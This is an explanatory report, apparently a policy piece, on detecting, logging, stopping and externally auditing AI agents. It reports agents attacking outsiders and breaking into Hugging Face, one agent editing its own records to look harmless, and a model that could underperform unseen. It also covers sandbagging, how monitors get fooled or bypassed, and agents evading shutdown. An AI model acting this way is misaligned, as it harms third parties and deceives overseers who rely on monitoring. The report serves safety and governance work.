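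The company should also review a sample of the roughly 980 alarms that the second check discards each day. On average, one of them is real. Someone who reviewed a random 50 a day would find a real one about every three weeks, which is slow but gives the company some idea of how many real alarms it is missing. The sample is especially useful if both checks rely on similar models, because the second check may then discard cases where the models share a blind spot.

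Counting single actions overstates the problem in one respect, because harmful actions are often related, as most were in AISI's tests. If all ten harmful actions came from the same agent, one alarm might be enough to expose the others. Grouping alarms by task also gives reviewers fewer cases to read and lets them see each action in context. The dental agent's cancellation, for example, looks routine until a reviewer sees that the later search found no free slots.

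Alarms from canaries need no such filtering. A canary is a decoy, such as a file or credential, that no legitimate task requires. The agencies suggest placing canaries where only an agent outside its intended boundary would come across them. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to touch a canary, so nearly every alarm deserves attention. But an agent that never comes across a canary, or recognises it as a decoy, sets off no alarm.

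### What an audit log has to contain

A monitor has to decide quickly, often with little context, while an audit log lets people review actions later, when they know better what to ask. For each action, these reviewers need to know who acted, on whose authority, what they did, when, and with what result.

| Question | What the entry contains | In the dental example |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The agent's own identity and the model version | The woman's scheduling agent, with the version of its model |
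| On whose authority? | The person, the permission used and any agents that passed it on | The woman, through a token that allows changes to her bookings |
| What? | The exact request and its target | Cancel Tuesday's appointment at the clinic |
| When? | A time from a clock the agent cannot set, and a sequence number | 10.02 and 14 seconds, entry 31 |
| With what result? | Success, failure or refusal, and the reply | The clinic confirmed the cancellation |

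An ordinary log often records only the account that made a request, so it is easy to leave out who authorized it. If the dental agent had passed the cancellation to a second agent, the account name alone would not show whether the woman had approved it, the first agent had ordered it or the second had acted on its own. If entries have sequence numbers, a missing entry leaves a visible gap.

TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* adds the user's input, the data and tools the model used, its reasoning, its output and any human intervention. The agencies also ask developers to keep rejected actions and tool calls. These are easy to ignore because they had no effect, but a failed attempt can come before a successful one, as it did at OpenAI in May.

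Testers also need to record how they set up the test environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to a single fault in one test scenario. In the case of OpenAI, one of those customers, a fictional target's name matched a real web address, and the model broke into the real site. If testers record the configuration of every run, a testing company that finds such a fault months later can identify the affected runs. Otherwise each customer has to search its own transcripts for signs of trouble.

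### How hash chains expose changes

Even a complete log is weak evidence if someone can edit it unnoticed. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to find different data that produce it too. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

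fingerprint *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

As a simplified example, suppose a program represents each entry as a number. Starting from 0, it calculates each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new entry's number and keeping the last two digits. Someone later changes the second entry from 30 to 31, perhaps to hide a cancellation.

| Entry | Original number | Original fingerprint | Number after the edit | Fingerprint after the edit |
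|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Cancel the appointment | 30 | 14 | 31 | 15 |
| Report to the woman | 45 | 43 | 45 | 50 |

The third entry is the same as before, but its fingerprint has changed from 43 to 50 because it depends on the second. Anyone who kept the original 43 can tell that somebody has altered the log. A two-digit fingerprint is easy to forge, because someone could invent different entries whose final fingerprint is also 43. A common modern hash has 64 characters, which makes such a forgery infeasible.

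The chain needs a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere a forger cannot reach. Otherwise, someone with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it, or delete the last hundred entries, and the remaining chain would still look consistent. If the operator sends the latest fingerprint to a separate organisation every hour, a forger can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being detected. More frequent copies shorten that period.

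A hash chain reveals later changes to a log, but not whether an entry was true when it was written. If the agent writes its own log and falsely records that it checked for other appointments before it cancelled, the chain will preserve the false entry. It also can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

### Whose record to believe

The best defence against false entries is to get the record from a system the agent doesn't control. Parnes treats the log of the system that received an action as evidence, and the agent's own account as only a claim. The clinic's booking system has to process a cancellation to carry it out, so it can record the event whether or not the agent mentions it. An agent's summary is more text from the same model, and it may contain mistakes or deliberate falsehoods. One agent in AISI's tests edited its earlier public activity to look harmless.

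The attack on Hugging Face shows how much evidence a targeted system can preserve. The company recovered a record of roughly 17,600 agent actions, according to SC Media. Outsiders could compare such a record with OpenAI's transcripts rather than rely on either company alone.

Receiving systems have weaknesses too. An agent that gains administrator access to one may be able to change its logs. The system may also lack information about who sent a request, and often has none about why it was sent. Some receiving systems record very little. Neither of the companies that Anthropic reached after its July review had noticed the break-in.

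The most informative check is therefore to compare the harness's log with the clinic's. If the harness recorded a request to cancel and the clinic recorded a cancellation two seconds later, both records are probably right. If the clinic recorded a cancellation that the harness didn't, the agent may have a route to the clinic that nobody is monitoring. An investigator who read only the more trustworthy log would miss that possibility. The comparison depends on accurate clocks, since a ten-minute difference between them can make a harmless order of events look suspicious.

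### How long records must last

In many logs, new entries replace the oldest when the allotted space or time runs out. Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue, who investigates cases where employees used AI tools without approval, says this begins immediately after an incident. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), she reports that firewall records of connections to AI services are often the first to be lost. She says companies have repeatedly spent three days looking for logs before discovering that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. This is one investigator's experience, without figures, but it fits the finding that AI logs are scattered.

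Records need to last longer than an incident can go undiscovered. A company with 30 days of logs would have had nothing left from the earliest of Anthropic's three July cases. Ninety days of logs would barely have covered the Medicare case and would not have covered the fourth Anthropic case. A year of logs would have covered them all and left some time to investigate. But these are only the cases that somebody discovered, so records may need to last longer than that.

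Limited storage is a weak reason for keeping basic entries only briefly. At two kilobytes each, a million entries a day take up 730 gigabytes a year, less than one copy of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Full prompts and reasoning take much more space. Saved copies of the model and its whole environment take even more, and the agencies ask for such copies only as far as an investigation needs them.

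Privacy is a better reason to delete records. The dental agent's log may contain a patient's calendar, messages and medical details, and a thief would find them all in one place. Participants in a NIST workshop identified this tension between preserving evidence and protecting sensitive information, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One compromise is to keep the basic entries for a long time, but store the message contents separately and delete them sooner. If the chain includes only a fingerprint of each message, the operator can delete the message without breaking the chain. An investigator who arrives later will then know that the agent sent a message, but not what it said.

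### What NIST's workshop found

More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and civil society attended the workshop on 14 May 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, its report, NIST IR 8621, concludes that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss hostile instructions hidden in text, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Participants recommended collecting data on the model's reasoning as a priority. This would fill a gap, but developers have reported that this reasoning can be incomplete, which limits how much investigators can infer from it.

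Investigators also struggle to reproduce incidents. A model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random from several likely options, so the same instructions can lead an agent along different paths. If an agent had a 97 per cent chance of repeating each of its original choices, it would repeat a sequence of 100 choices only about 5 per cent of the time. Saving the settings that control this randomness helps but may not be enough, because websites change and developers withdraw old models.

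A failed attempt to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that it did not happen or will not happen again. If an agent misbehaves in 8 per cent of runs, ten new runs have a 43 per cent chance of showing nothing wrong. Investigators would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity argued at the workshop that investigations fail unless, before an incident, someone has recorded the conditions needed to reproduce a run (abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, 2026). This means saving the model version, settings, instructions, tools and every reply from outside systems. With those records, investigators can replay what the agent did without running the model again. They can also run the model many times from the same starting point to estimate how often it goes wrong.

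Good isolation can make records harder to keep, because deleting a machine after each task also deletes any evidence that nobody has copied elsewhere. In his workshop abstract, James Perry of the security firm CrowdStrike described AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged. An operator who uses single-use machines therefore has to send their logs to separate storage while the agent is working, since the end of the task may be too late.

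A company that uses an AI agent may also depend on other companies for evidence, with a model provider, a cloud provider and a reseller each holding part of the record. Workshop participants called for contracts that include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to preserve evidence. Without these terms, a company whose agent did something harmful might have to rely on its supplier's goodwill to get the records needed to explain why. Researchers who study incidents across many companies have even less evidence. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University found that existing documentation often relies on second-hand accounts and lacks basic information about the systems involved.

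NIST plans to revise its guidance on incident response and may update its guidance on logs to cover AI systems. MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines. Organisations that deploy agents in the meantime have to decide for themselves what to record, and they cannot later recover entries they chose not to make.

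## How quickly must dangerous behaviour be detected and stopped?

An alarm helps people control an agent only if they can act on it before the harm is final. After that, it can only help them investigate and compensate whoever suffered. The condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is final

Response time starts at the harmful action and has three stages. Detection lasts until the alarm reaches someone who can respond, the decision lasts until there is an order to stop, and stopping lasts until the agent can do no further harm. A total of an hour may be quick enough for an agent that edits documents but far too slow for one that sends money.

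### Which actions people can undo

The right-hand side of the inequality depends on how easily people can reverse the action.

| Kind of action | Example | Time until the harm is final |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Changing a document whose earlier versions the system keeps | As long as it keeps them |
| Reversible at a cost | Sending a payment that the bank can recall for a fee | Until the recall period ends |
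| Irreversible | Publishing someone's medical notes | None |

When an action is irreversible, there is no time to stop the harm after the agent has acted. Faster monitoring can't solve this, so the safeguard has to take effect before the agent acts.

The same action can belong in different rows depending on the circumstances. A deleted file can be restored only if there is a backup. An email can be cancelled for ten minutes if the mail system waits that long before sending it. Quantity matters too, since a company can easily absorb one wrong refund but may not survive ten thousand.

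Some deadlines are also unknown in advance. The dental patient loses her Tuesday slot when someone else books it, which could happen in two minutes or two weeks. An operator who plans for the average wait will be too late about half the time or more, so planning for a short wait is safer.

### A payment agent that goes wrong

Suppose an agent starts making 200 wrong payments an hour, and the bank can cancel each one up to 30 minutes after it is made. A monitor takes 10 minutes to raise the alarm, a manager takes 25 to decide, and revoking the agent's access takes 5. Assume revoking access also cancels every payment that isn't yet final.

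The response takes 40 minutes, which is 10 minutes too long. By then the agent has made about 133 payments. The bank can still cancel those from the last 30 minutes, but the 33 or so from the first 10 minutes are final. For a steady stream of payments, the loss is:

final payments = payments per minute × (response time − time until each is final)

If the result is negative, the company loses nothing.

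| Arrangement | Response time | Time until final | Final payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 33 |
| The company holds each payment for 45 minutes before it can become final | 40 minutes | 45 minutes | 0 |
| A cap of 20 payments an hour | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 |
| The alarm stops the agent automatically | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 0 |
| The alarm comes at night and nobody decides for seven hours | 435 minutes | 30 minutes | 1,350 |

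The hold saves every payment, but with only five minutes to spare. If detection took 20 minutes instead of 10, about 17 payments would become final despite the hold. The cap never prevents all losses, but it still limits them when detection fails, so it makes sense to use both. If the problem went unnoticed for three days, the company with the hold would lose more than 14,000 payments and the company with the cap about 1,400.

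The last row supports advice from Britain's NCSC. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when people are there to watch, and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective.

#### OpenAI's two half-hours

Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, on-call staff saw no need to stop the run, and it continued for another week.

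An hour would still be too slow for the payment agent. With five more minutes for revocation, about 117 payments would become final. The target also doesn't limit how long harmful activity can go unnoticed, because the first half-hour starts only when the monitoring system detects something. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

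Automatic shutdown removes the time a person needs to decide. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told two members of Congress that its engineers are developing it. Participants in NIST's May workshop had warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk. But most alarms may be false, and a company that halts all its work at each one will soon switch the mechanism off. A short automatic pause is more tolerable. If the program only suspends payments while the manager takes her 25 minutes, a false alarm makes the suppliers wait less than half an hour.

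### Holds, caps, rehearsal and rollback

A hold delays an action's final effect, giving people longer to respond. It suits payments and outgoing mail, where a delay usually does little harm, but not rerouting ambulances. Like permissions, the hold has to be enforced by a system the agent can't change, because otherwise the agent could remove it.

A cap limits how much harm can build up during the response. If the company's agent normally makes 15 payments an hour, a cap of 20 barely restricts it. The cap must apply to all the company's agents together, since ten copies with a cap of 20 each could still make 200 payments an hour. Caps matter most for behaviour that monitors miss altogether. In one Anthropic test, half of the 40 specially designed simulated attacks went undetected by monitoring in all ten trials, according to Axios.

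Having an agent rehearse its work on a copy makes it possible to detect dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. A payment agent, for example, could run its whole batch against a copy of the accounts, and a separate program could compare the result with the company's orders before releasing any money. But the copy doesn't include the suppliers, so the rehearsal can't show how they would react to a strange message.

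Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. If the operator saves a copy every hour, restoring the latest copy erases at most an hour of legitimate work along with the agent's changes. Rollback works only on systems the operator controls. OpenAI could rebuild its own package service, but it couldn't restore the confidentiality of data its agents had already taken from Hugging Face.

### How well human approval works

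The obvious safeguard for irreversible steps is for a person to approve each one first. Turner explains that the NCSC distinguishes three arrangements. A human *in* the loop approves actions before they happen, a human *on* the loop watches and can intervene, and a human *out* of the loop reviews nothing. Only someone in the loop can prevent the first irreversible action. Someone on the loop has to detect and stop dangerous behaviour quickly enough to satisfy the time inequality. If nobody is in either position, limits and automatic stops are the only safeguards.

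Human approval may become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times, reports that almost 30 per cent of people in a Volvo Cars experiment let a semi-autonomous car crash straight into an object on the road. In a simulated emergency, students followed robots away from the fire exits. If people defer to machines when their own safety seems to be at stake, they may well do so when asked to approve a supplier's invoice.

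In these experiments, the people in the car had to notice a problem and intervene, whereas an approver can prevent an action by doing nothing. That should favour the approver, but the advantage disappears once clicking "allow" becomes a habit. The column also describes an eight-month study of generative AI at a US technology company, where higher productivity came with mental fatigue, burnout and poorer decisions. The study covered real work, but it concerns the general strain of directing and reviewing AI output, not how often people approve a harmful action.

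Human review had mixed results in cases involving agents in 2026. During AISI's tests, a maintainer refused malicious code even though the agent had invented several people to argue for it. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, AISI considered human review critical to limiting the damage. At Meta, however, an engineer followed an agent's bad advice and exposed company data. The maintainer was judging a single proposal from strangers and was free to refuse it. An employee who approves requests all day from an agent that is nearly always right has less reason to be suspicious. Three or four such cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that the reliability of human approval depends heavily on the approver's position.

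It also depends on workload. If an agent makes 200 payments an hour, even a brief 30-second check of each takes 100 minutes, so one person can't keep up. A company that assigns one person anyway mainly ends up with someone to blame when a payment goes wrong. The scholar Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

#### Singapore's checkpoints

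Singapore's government has tried to address this problem with a framework for companies, launched in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first in the world to include a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The agency behind it, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that automation bias has become a bigger concern as agents grow more capable. It therefore asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints" where a person must approve an agent's next step. Fintech News Singapore reports that these are especially for irreversible actions such as payments.

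Under this approach, the payment agent might need approval only for a supplier's first payment, a change of bank details or an unusually large sum. If that covers 10 payments in 200, one person has six minutes for each, enough to look up the order and ring the supplier. According to an opinion piece in the Norwegian technology outlet Digi.no, the framework also confines agents to defined zones and uses "watchdog" agents to report deviations. The piece cites the MIT researcher Thomas Malone, who wants people to set mandates, limits and stop rules in advance instead of approving a stream of finished decisions.

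Checkpoints work only if someone has identified the irreversible steps beforehand. Payments are easy to identify, but AISI's staff hadn't thought they needed to tell agents to leave strangers alone, so they might not have put a checkpoint on actions involving strangers either. An agent can also get around a checkpoint and reach the same result, for example by changing the bank details in a file that the payment system reads. The checkpoint therefore belongs at the system that carries out the action, because every route ends there.

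### What has to stop

Ending an agent's process prevents it from choosing new steps, but much of what it has already started can continue.

| What may continue | Example | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued actions | Payments waiting at the bank | Cancel them in the system that holds the queue |
| Delegated tasks | A second agent that the first asked for help | Cancel every task that came from the first agent |
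| Live credentials | A token copied to another machine | Revoke it, and confirm that services refuse it |
| Other copies | The same agent at work in another sandbox | Pause similar agents until someone has checked them |
| Things left behind | A script that restarts the agent at midnight | Rebuild the machine from a clean copy and close any accounts the agent made |

A backlog of actions waiting to be cancelled can by itself determine how much is lost. In the payment example, about 100 payments are still recallable when the revocation takes effect at minute 40. If revocation only blocks new payments and a clerk has to cancel the old ones by hand at one a minute, she can cancel at most 30 before the last becomes final at minute 70. The company then loses about 103 payments instead of the 33 that were already final at minute 40.

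The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026 takes this broader view of stopping. It recommends that organisations always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous activity at once, which Turner reports may require rapidly restricting network access and cutting the connection between agents and the model infrastructure. Without the model, the harness receives no new requests, but a script the agent has already started can keep running, so the operator has to cut the network too. The NCSC also wants named people to be responsible for each agent's activity, so that there is someone to alert. *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*, by Greenberg, quotes the agency's earlier guidance that an agent an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment".

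Participants in NIST's workshop similarly concluded that isolating one host may not stop an agent, because the agent may have access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They wanted containment to follow the agent's permissions, which means blocking it everywhere its credentials work.

#### Stopping too little or too much

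An operator has to choose how much to stop. MuleSoft, a company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company promises that the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a seller's claim about its own product. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

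Stopping only a few agents may miss a related one, but a broader shutdown interrupts harmless work. Japan AISI warns that organisations that can't see how far an incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. When the UK AI Security Institute discovered its own incident, it stopped all related evaluations, not just the run that had set off the alarm. This caused little disruption because nobody outside depended on the tests, but a hospital that stopped every agent at once might delay treatment.

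Stopping the dental agent after it cancels the old appointment but before it books a new one leaves the patient without an appointment. Developers can reduce this risk by having the agent book the new appointment first, so that the patient still has one if the agent is interrupted at any point.

Some proposals would also stop AI through its hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Withholding the authorisation would deprive a system of computing power even if its operator had lost control of the software. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank acknowledges that they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all such chips. It would be a last resort and a slow way to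 stop a single faulty payment agent.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

The five minutes for revocation in the payment example are only a guess until someone measures them. A shutdown drill tests whether an agent, its delegated tasks and its access all stop when ordered. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes one for broadband companies, whose agents may change network settings or customers' accounts. He is a behavioural scientist who runs a consultancy, and his article is an opinion piece, but the procedure is specific enough to follow:

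1. The operator gives a test agent a credential that expires at a set time. Any task it delegates must inherit the same limits.
2. An authorised employee asks the agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a notification waiting to go to a supplier.
3. Halfway through, before the credential expires, the employee withdraws permission.
4. Someone checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credential no longer works, the delegated tasks have ended and the logs recorded it all. A green light on the agent's own dashboard doesn't count.
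5. If anything continued, the operator repairs the fault before giving the agent more access.

The operator should also record the time from the order to stop until the AI system's last action anywhere, which is the "time to stop" in the inequality. It may be longer than the employee expects, because some services accept a revoked token until it expires. An unannounced drill at night would also measure the decision time, which accounts for the largest part of the delay in the payment example.

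Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should run shutdown drills on teams of agents and give the agents no system access until they pass. In these drills, the operator stops one agent and checks whether the others take over its work. Testing one OpenAI agent alone would have missed much of what happened at Hugging Face, where hundreds worked together.

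Tsipursky recommends a second test in which the agent summarises a document containing a hostile instruction, such as an order to forward records to a strange address, presented as a new security policy. This tests whether the operator will need the stop command at all.

A drill is easier to pass when the agent cooperates. To make it harder, the operator can use an environment where the test agent can do no damage and instruct it to continue after the order to stop, using any access it still has. The drill still covers only the ways of continuing that this agent tries.

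### The ten US practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is the fullest official account of how to prepare for and respond to such incidents. "Super intelligence" (SI) here means AI, not systems cleverer than people, because an executive order told US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

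The practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy such agents may use them too. They build on NIST's guidance for cybersecurity incidents and follow its sequence from preparation to reporting.

| Stage | Practice | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Narrow access; a control policy that software enforces automatically; ways to block or end activity rapidly |
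| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Severity scores, drills, a channel for reports from outsiders, independent auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | A defined boundary for each agent; monitoring of model, harness, host and network |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Monitors that agents can't reach and that people and AI systems have tried to defeat |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Tamper-resistant logs; saved models and environments as far as the investigation needs them |
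| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Automatic stops for affected runs; a pause for similar agents; revoked credentials; rebuilt environments |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Clean copies, repaired flaws and working safeguards before any restart |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notice to everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited |
| Report | 9. Government | Legally required reports first, then voluntary ones on incidents and near-misses |
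| Report | 10. The public | Details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Developers should decide before an incident which events call for which response, so that nobody has to invent a policy during one. They should start or resume a run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, as the National Law Review reports, though one assessment can cover several runs. How many similar agents they pause depends on the severity of the incident, according to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*. The agencies leave severity scoring to future work, so developers will have to draw up their own scales for now.

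The recovery stage deals with the pressure to restart. Developers should check that monitors, logs, allowlists, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions against them. Someone then documents the decision to resume and the remaining risk. Replay is a sensible minimum, but it tests only the route the agents took last time. When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July, agents soon found a different route.

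Incidents during training need special care, because training rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. If a developer responds by penalising the model whenever a monitor raises an alarm, the model may learn to avoid the harmful action, or to carry it out without setting off the monitor. The agencies therefore ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour behind the incident nor makes later incidents harder to detect.

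#### Outside victims

Parnes, the security executive who criticised the agencies' choice of monitoring layers, also objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. However, the agencies do ask developers to accept reports from outsiders, notify even those whose systems an agent only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with victims' security staff.

Still, the practices are written for whoever runs the agents, and a victim is in a much weaker position. The owner of an attacked website can't revoke the agent's credentials with its operator or pause its other copies. If the owner notices nothing, the time to detect includes the time the developer takes to find and report the incident, which was 84 days in the Medicare case. By then several people may have obtained a stolen password. The objection is therefore strongest for victims with little security monitoring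 of their own, who depend almost entirely on a voluntary notice.

Turner reports that the NCSC's advice encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for third parties to attribute, for instance by using internet addresses that anyone can look up and including identifying details in outgoing messages. This helps a little, because Hugging Face could then have seen from its own logs whom to call, instead of announcing an intrusion by an unknown attacker. But it works only while the agent uses its operator's connection, and the agent whose traffic exposed AISI's incident had sent data through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

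Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, another opinion piece, points out that there is no common international record of failures and near-misses, even though a developer, a tester and a cloud company in three different countries may all use the same system. It proposes a standard report that covers the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The ninth practice encourages voluntary reports to two American agencies. These may help the agencies spot a pattern, but they don't ensure that a tester in London or Singapore will hear about it before starting the next run.

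## What can outside testers establish that a developer cannot?

A developer can run almost any test on its own systems that an outsider can, and it usually understands them better. But its customers and regulators can't tell how hard it looked for problems, or whether it would have published a bad result. Outside testers can give them evidence from someone with less to lose from bad news, and they have also found flaws that developers' own staff missed. How much they can establish depends on what they test, what the developer lets them see and what they are free to publish.

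### Abilities, behaviour and safeguards

A test of ability measures whether a model can do something, such as break into a practice network, when told to try. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the model might have succeeded with a better harness or more time, or might have held back. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when instructed to underperform, could do so in ways that even monitors designed to detect this missed.

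A test of behaviour measures what a model does when it has a choice. For example, a tester could give the dental agent permission to cancel appointments, tell it to ask first, and count how often it cancels without asking. The count applies only to that prompt, harness and set of filters. AISI's July tests were meant to measure ability, but the agents' attacks on outsiders provided evidence about behaviour.

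Testers of safeguards assume that an agent will misbehave and check whether anything would stop or report it. They can play the agent's part or instruct a model to attack. The result therefore doesn't depend on what the model would do unprompted, and one successful attack proves that the safeguards have a flaw.

Developers may argue that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous, because it wouldn't, or because it couldn't get away with it. A tester who has examined only the model's abilities can't confirm the second or third claim.

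### What each level of access allows

| Access | What testers get | What they can conclude | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product with its filters on | How the product responds to the requests they try | What the model could do without filters |
| Filters removed | The model without its usual refusals or blocks, often before release | Roughly how capable the model is | Whether the filters work, and how the company uses the model itself |
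| Internal records | Unpublished reports, transcripts, test results and written answers from staff | Whether the company's evidence supports its claims | Whether the records are complete and match the live systems |
| Employee-like access | Live monitors and sandboxes, staff and documents | Whether the safeguards work in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope, or that changes after they leave |

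Most outside evaluations have used the first two levels, usually by sending requests to a model over the internet. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, explains the limits of this approach in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the most severe risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitors and procedures as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since OpenAI later chose it as an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face attack supports the argument, because it came from internal testing and involved an unreleased model. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agent traffic goes unmonitored. But according to Charnock and colleagues, its monitors for models' written reasoning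 did not run on the cyber tests that led to the attack, a gap that nobody could have discovered by questioning the released model.

An outsider with access to internal records can check a company's argument. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR saw unpublished material as well as the report, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. Someone who had read only the public version might have suspected this, but couldn't have ruled out that Anthropic was keeping the missing evidence confidential. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as a result. METR was more positive about a separate Anthropic report on sabotage, which it read unredacted. Its *Review of the Anthropic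 Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

Outside testers can also compare incidents across companies that would not show such records to each other, while a single developer can list only its own. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered a detailed questionnaire. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

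### The case for embedded assessments

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, usually in the developer's offices. The fullest account of how to run one is the September 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They want evaluators to see what the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see.

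Outside evaluators could test the live system instead of a reconstruction that may already be out of date. They could question staff, follow up surprises and notice when an official account differs from what happens in practice. Sensitive material could stay on the developer's premises. Evaluators might also find flaws before those flaws cause an incident, and if an incident happened anyway, they would already know the systems and have the necessary contracts in place.

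Other industries have long had resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each nuclear power plant. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks. These inspectors have legal authority, whereas AI companies have so far hosted embedded evaluators voluntarily.

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an assessment into seven questions.

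| Question | Main options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; their security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the developer giving reasons for any refusal |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period; until evaluators have answered their questions; continuously | Continuously |
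| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all four in advance, and let evaluators keep editorial control |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; only that the review happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, followed by the developer's published response |
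| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board or a similar body; a government | A named senior employee, then the board, and in future a government body if both fail |

Continuous access is the most demanding recommendation. Charnock and colleagues justify it on the grounds that developers change their models, monitors and permissions so quickly that a finding can be out of date within months. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may also pick a time when it expects a good result. Regular reviews avoid this but give staff time to prepare. Unannounced reviews are harder to prepare for but expensive to arrange when each visitor needs vetting and an escort. Evaluators who are always on site avoid most of these problems, though they may become too friendly with the staff. The paper therefore suggests that off-site colleagues periodically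 review their findings.

Without legal protection, an evaluator who attacks a company's monitors to test them could be sued. The paper recommends that companies promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and that agreements preserve evaluators' rights as whistleblowers.

These recommendations rest mainly on experience in other industries and on two short assessments of AI developers. The paper reports no known attempt at an embedded assessment of sandboxes and permissions, one of its three minimum areas. David Rein of METR and Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, commented on the paper. Both men's organisations do this kind of work, so they know the practical problems but also stand to gain from more of it.

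### The first assessments

#### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available for questions. He found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's sabotage report.

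Some agents' activity never reached a monitor, and where monitors were in place, misleading text could reliably fool them. Anthropic fixed one gap in coverage within 24 hours of hearing about it. METR considered another flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider with less access would probably have missed it.

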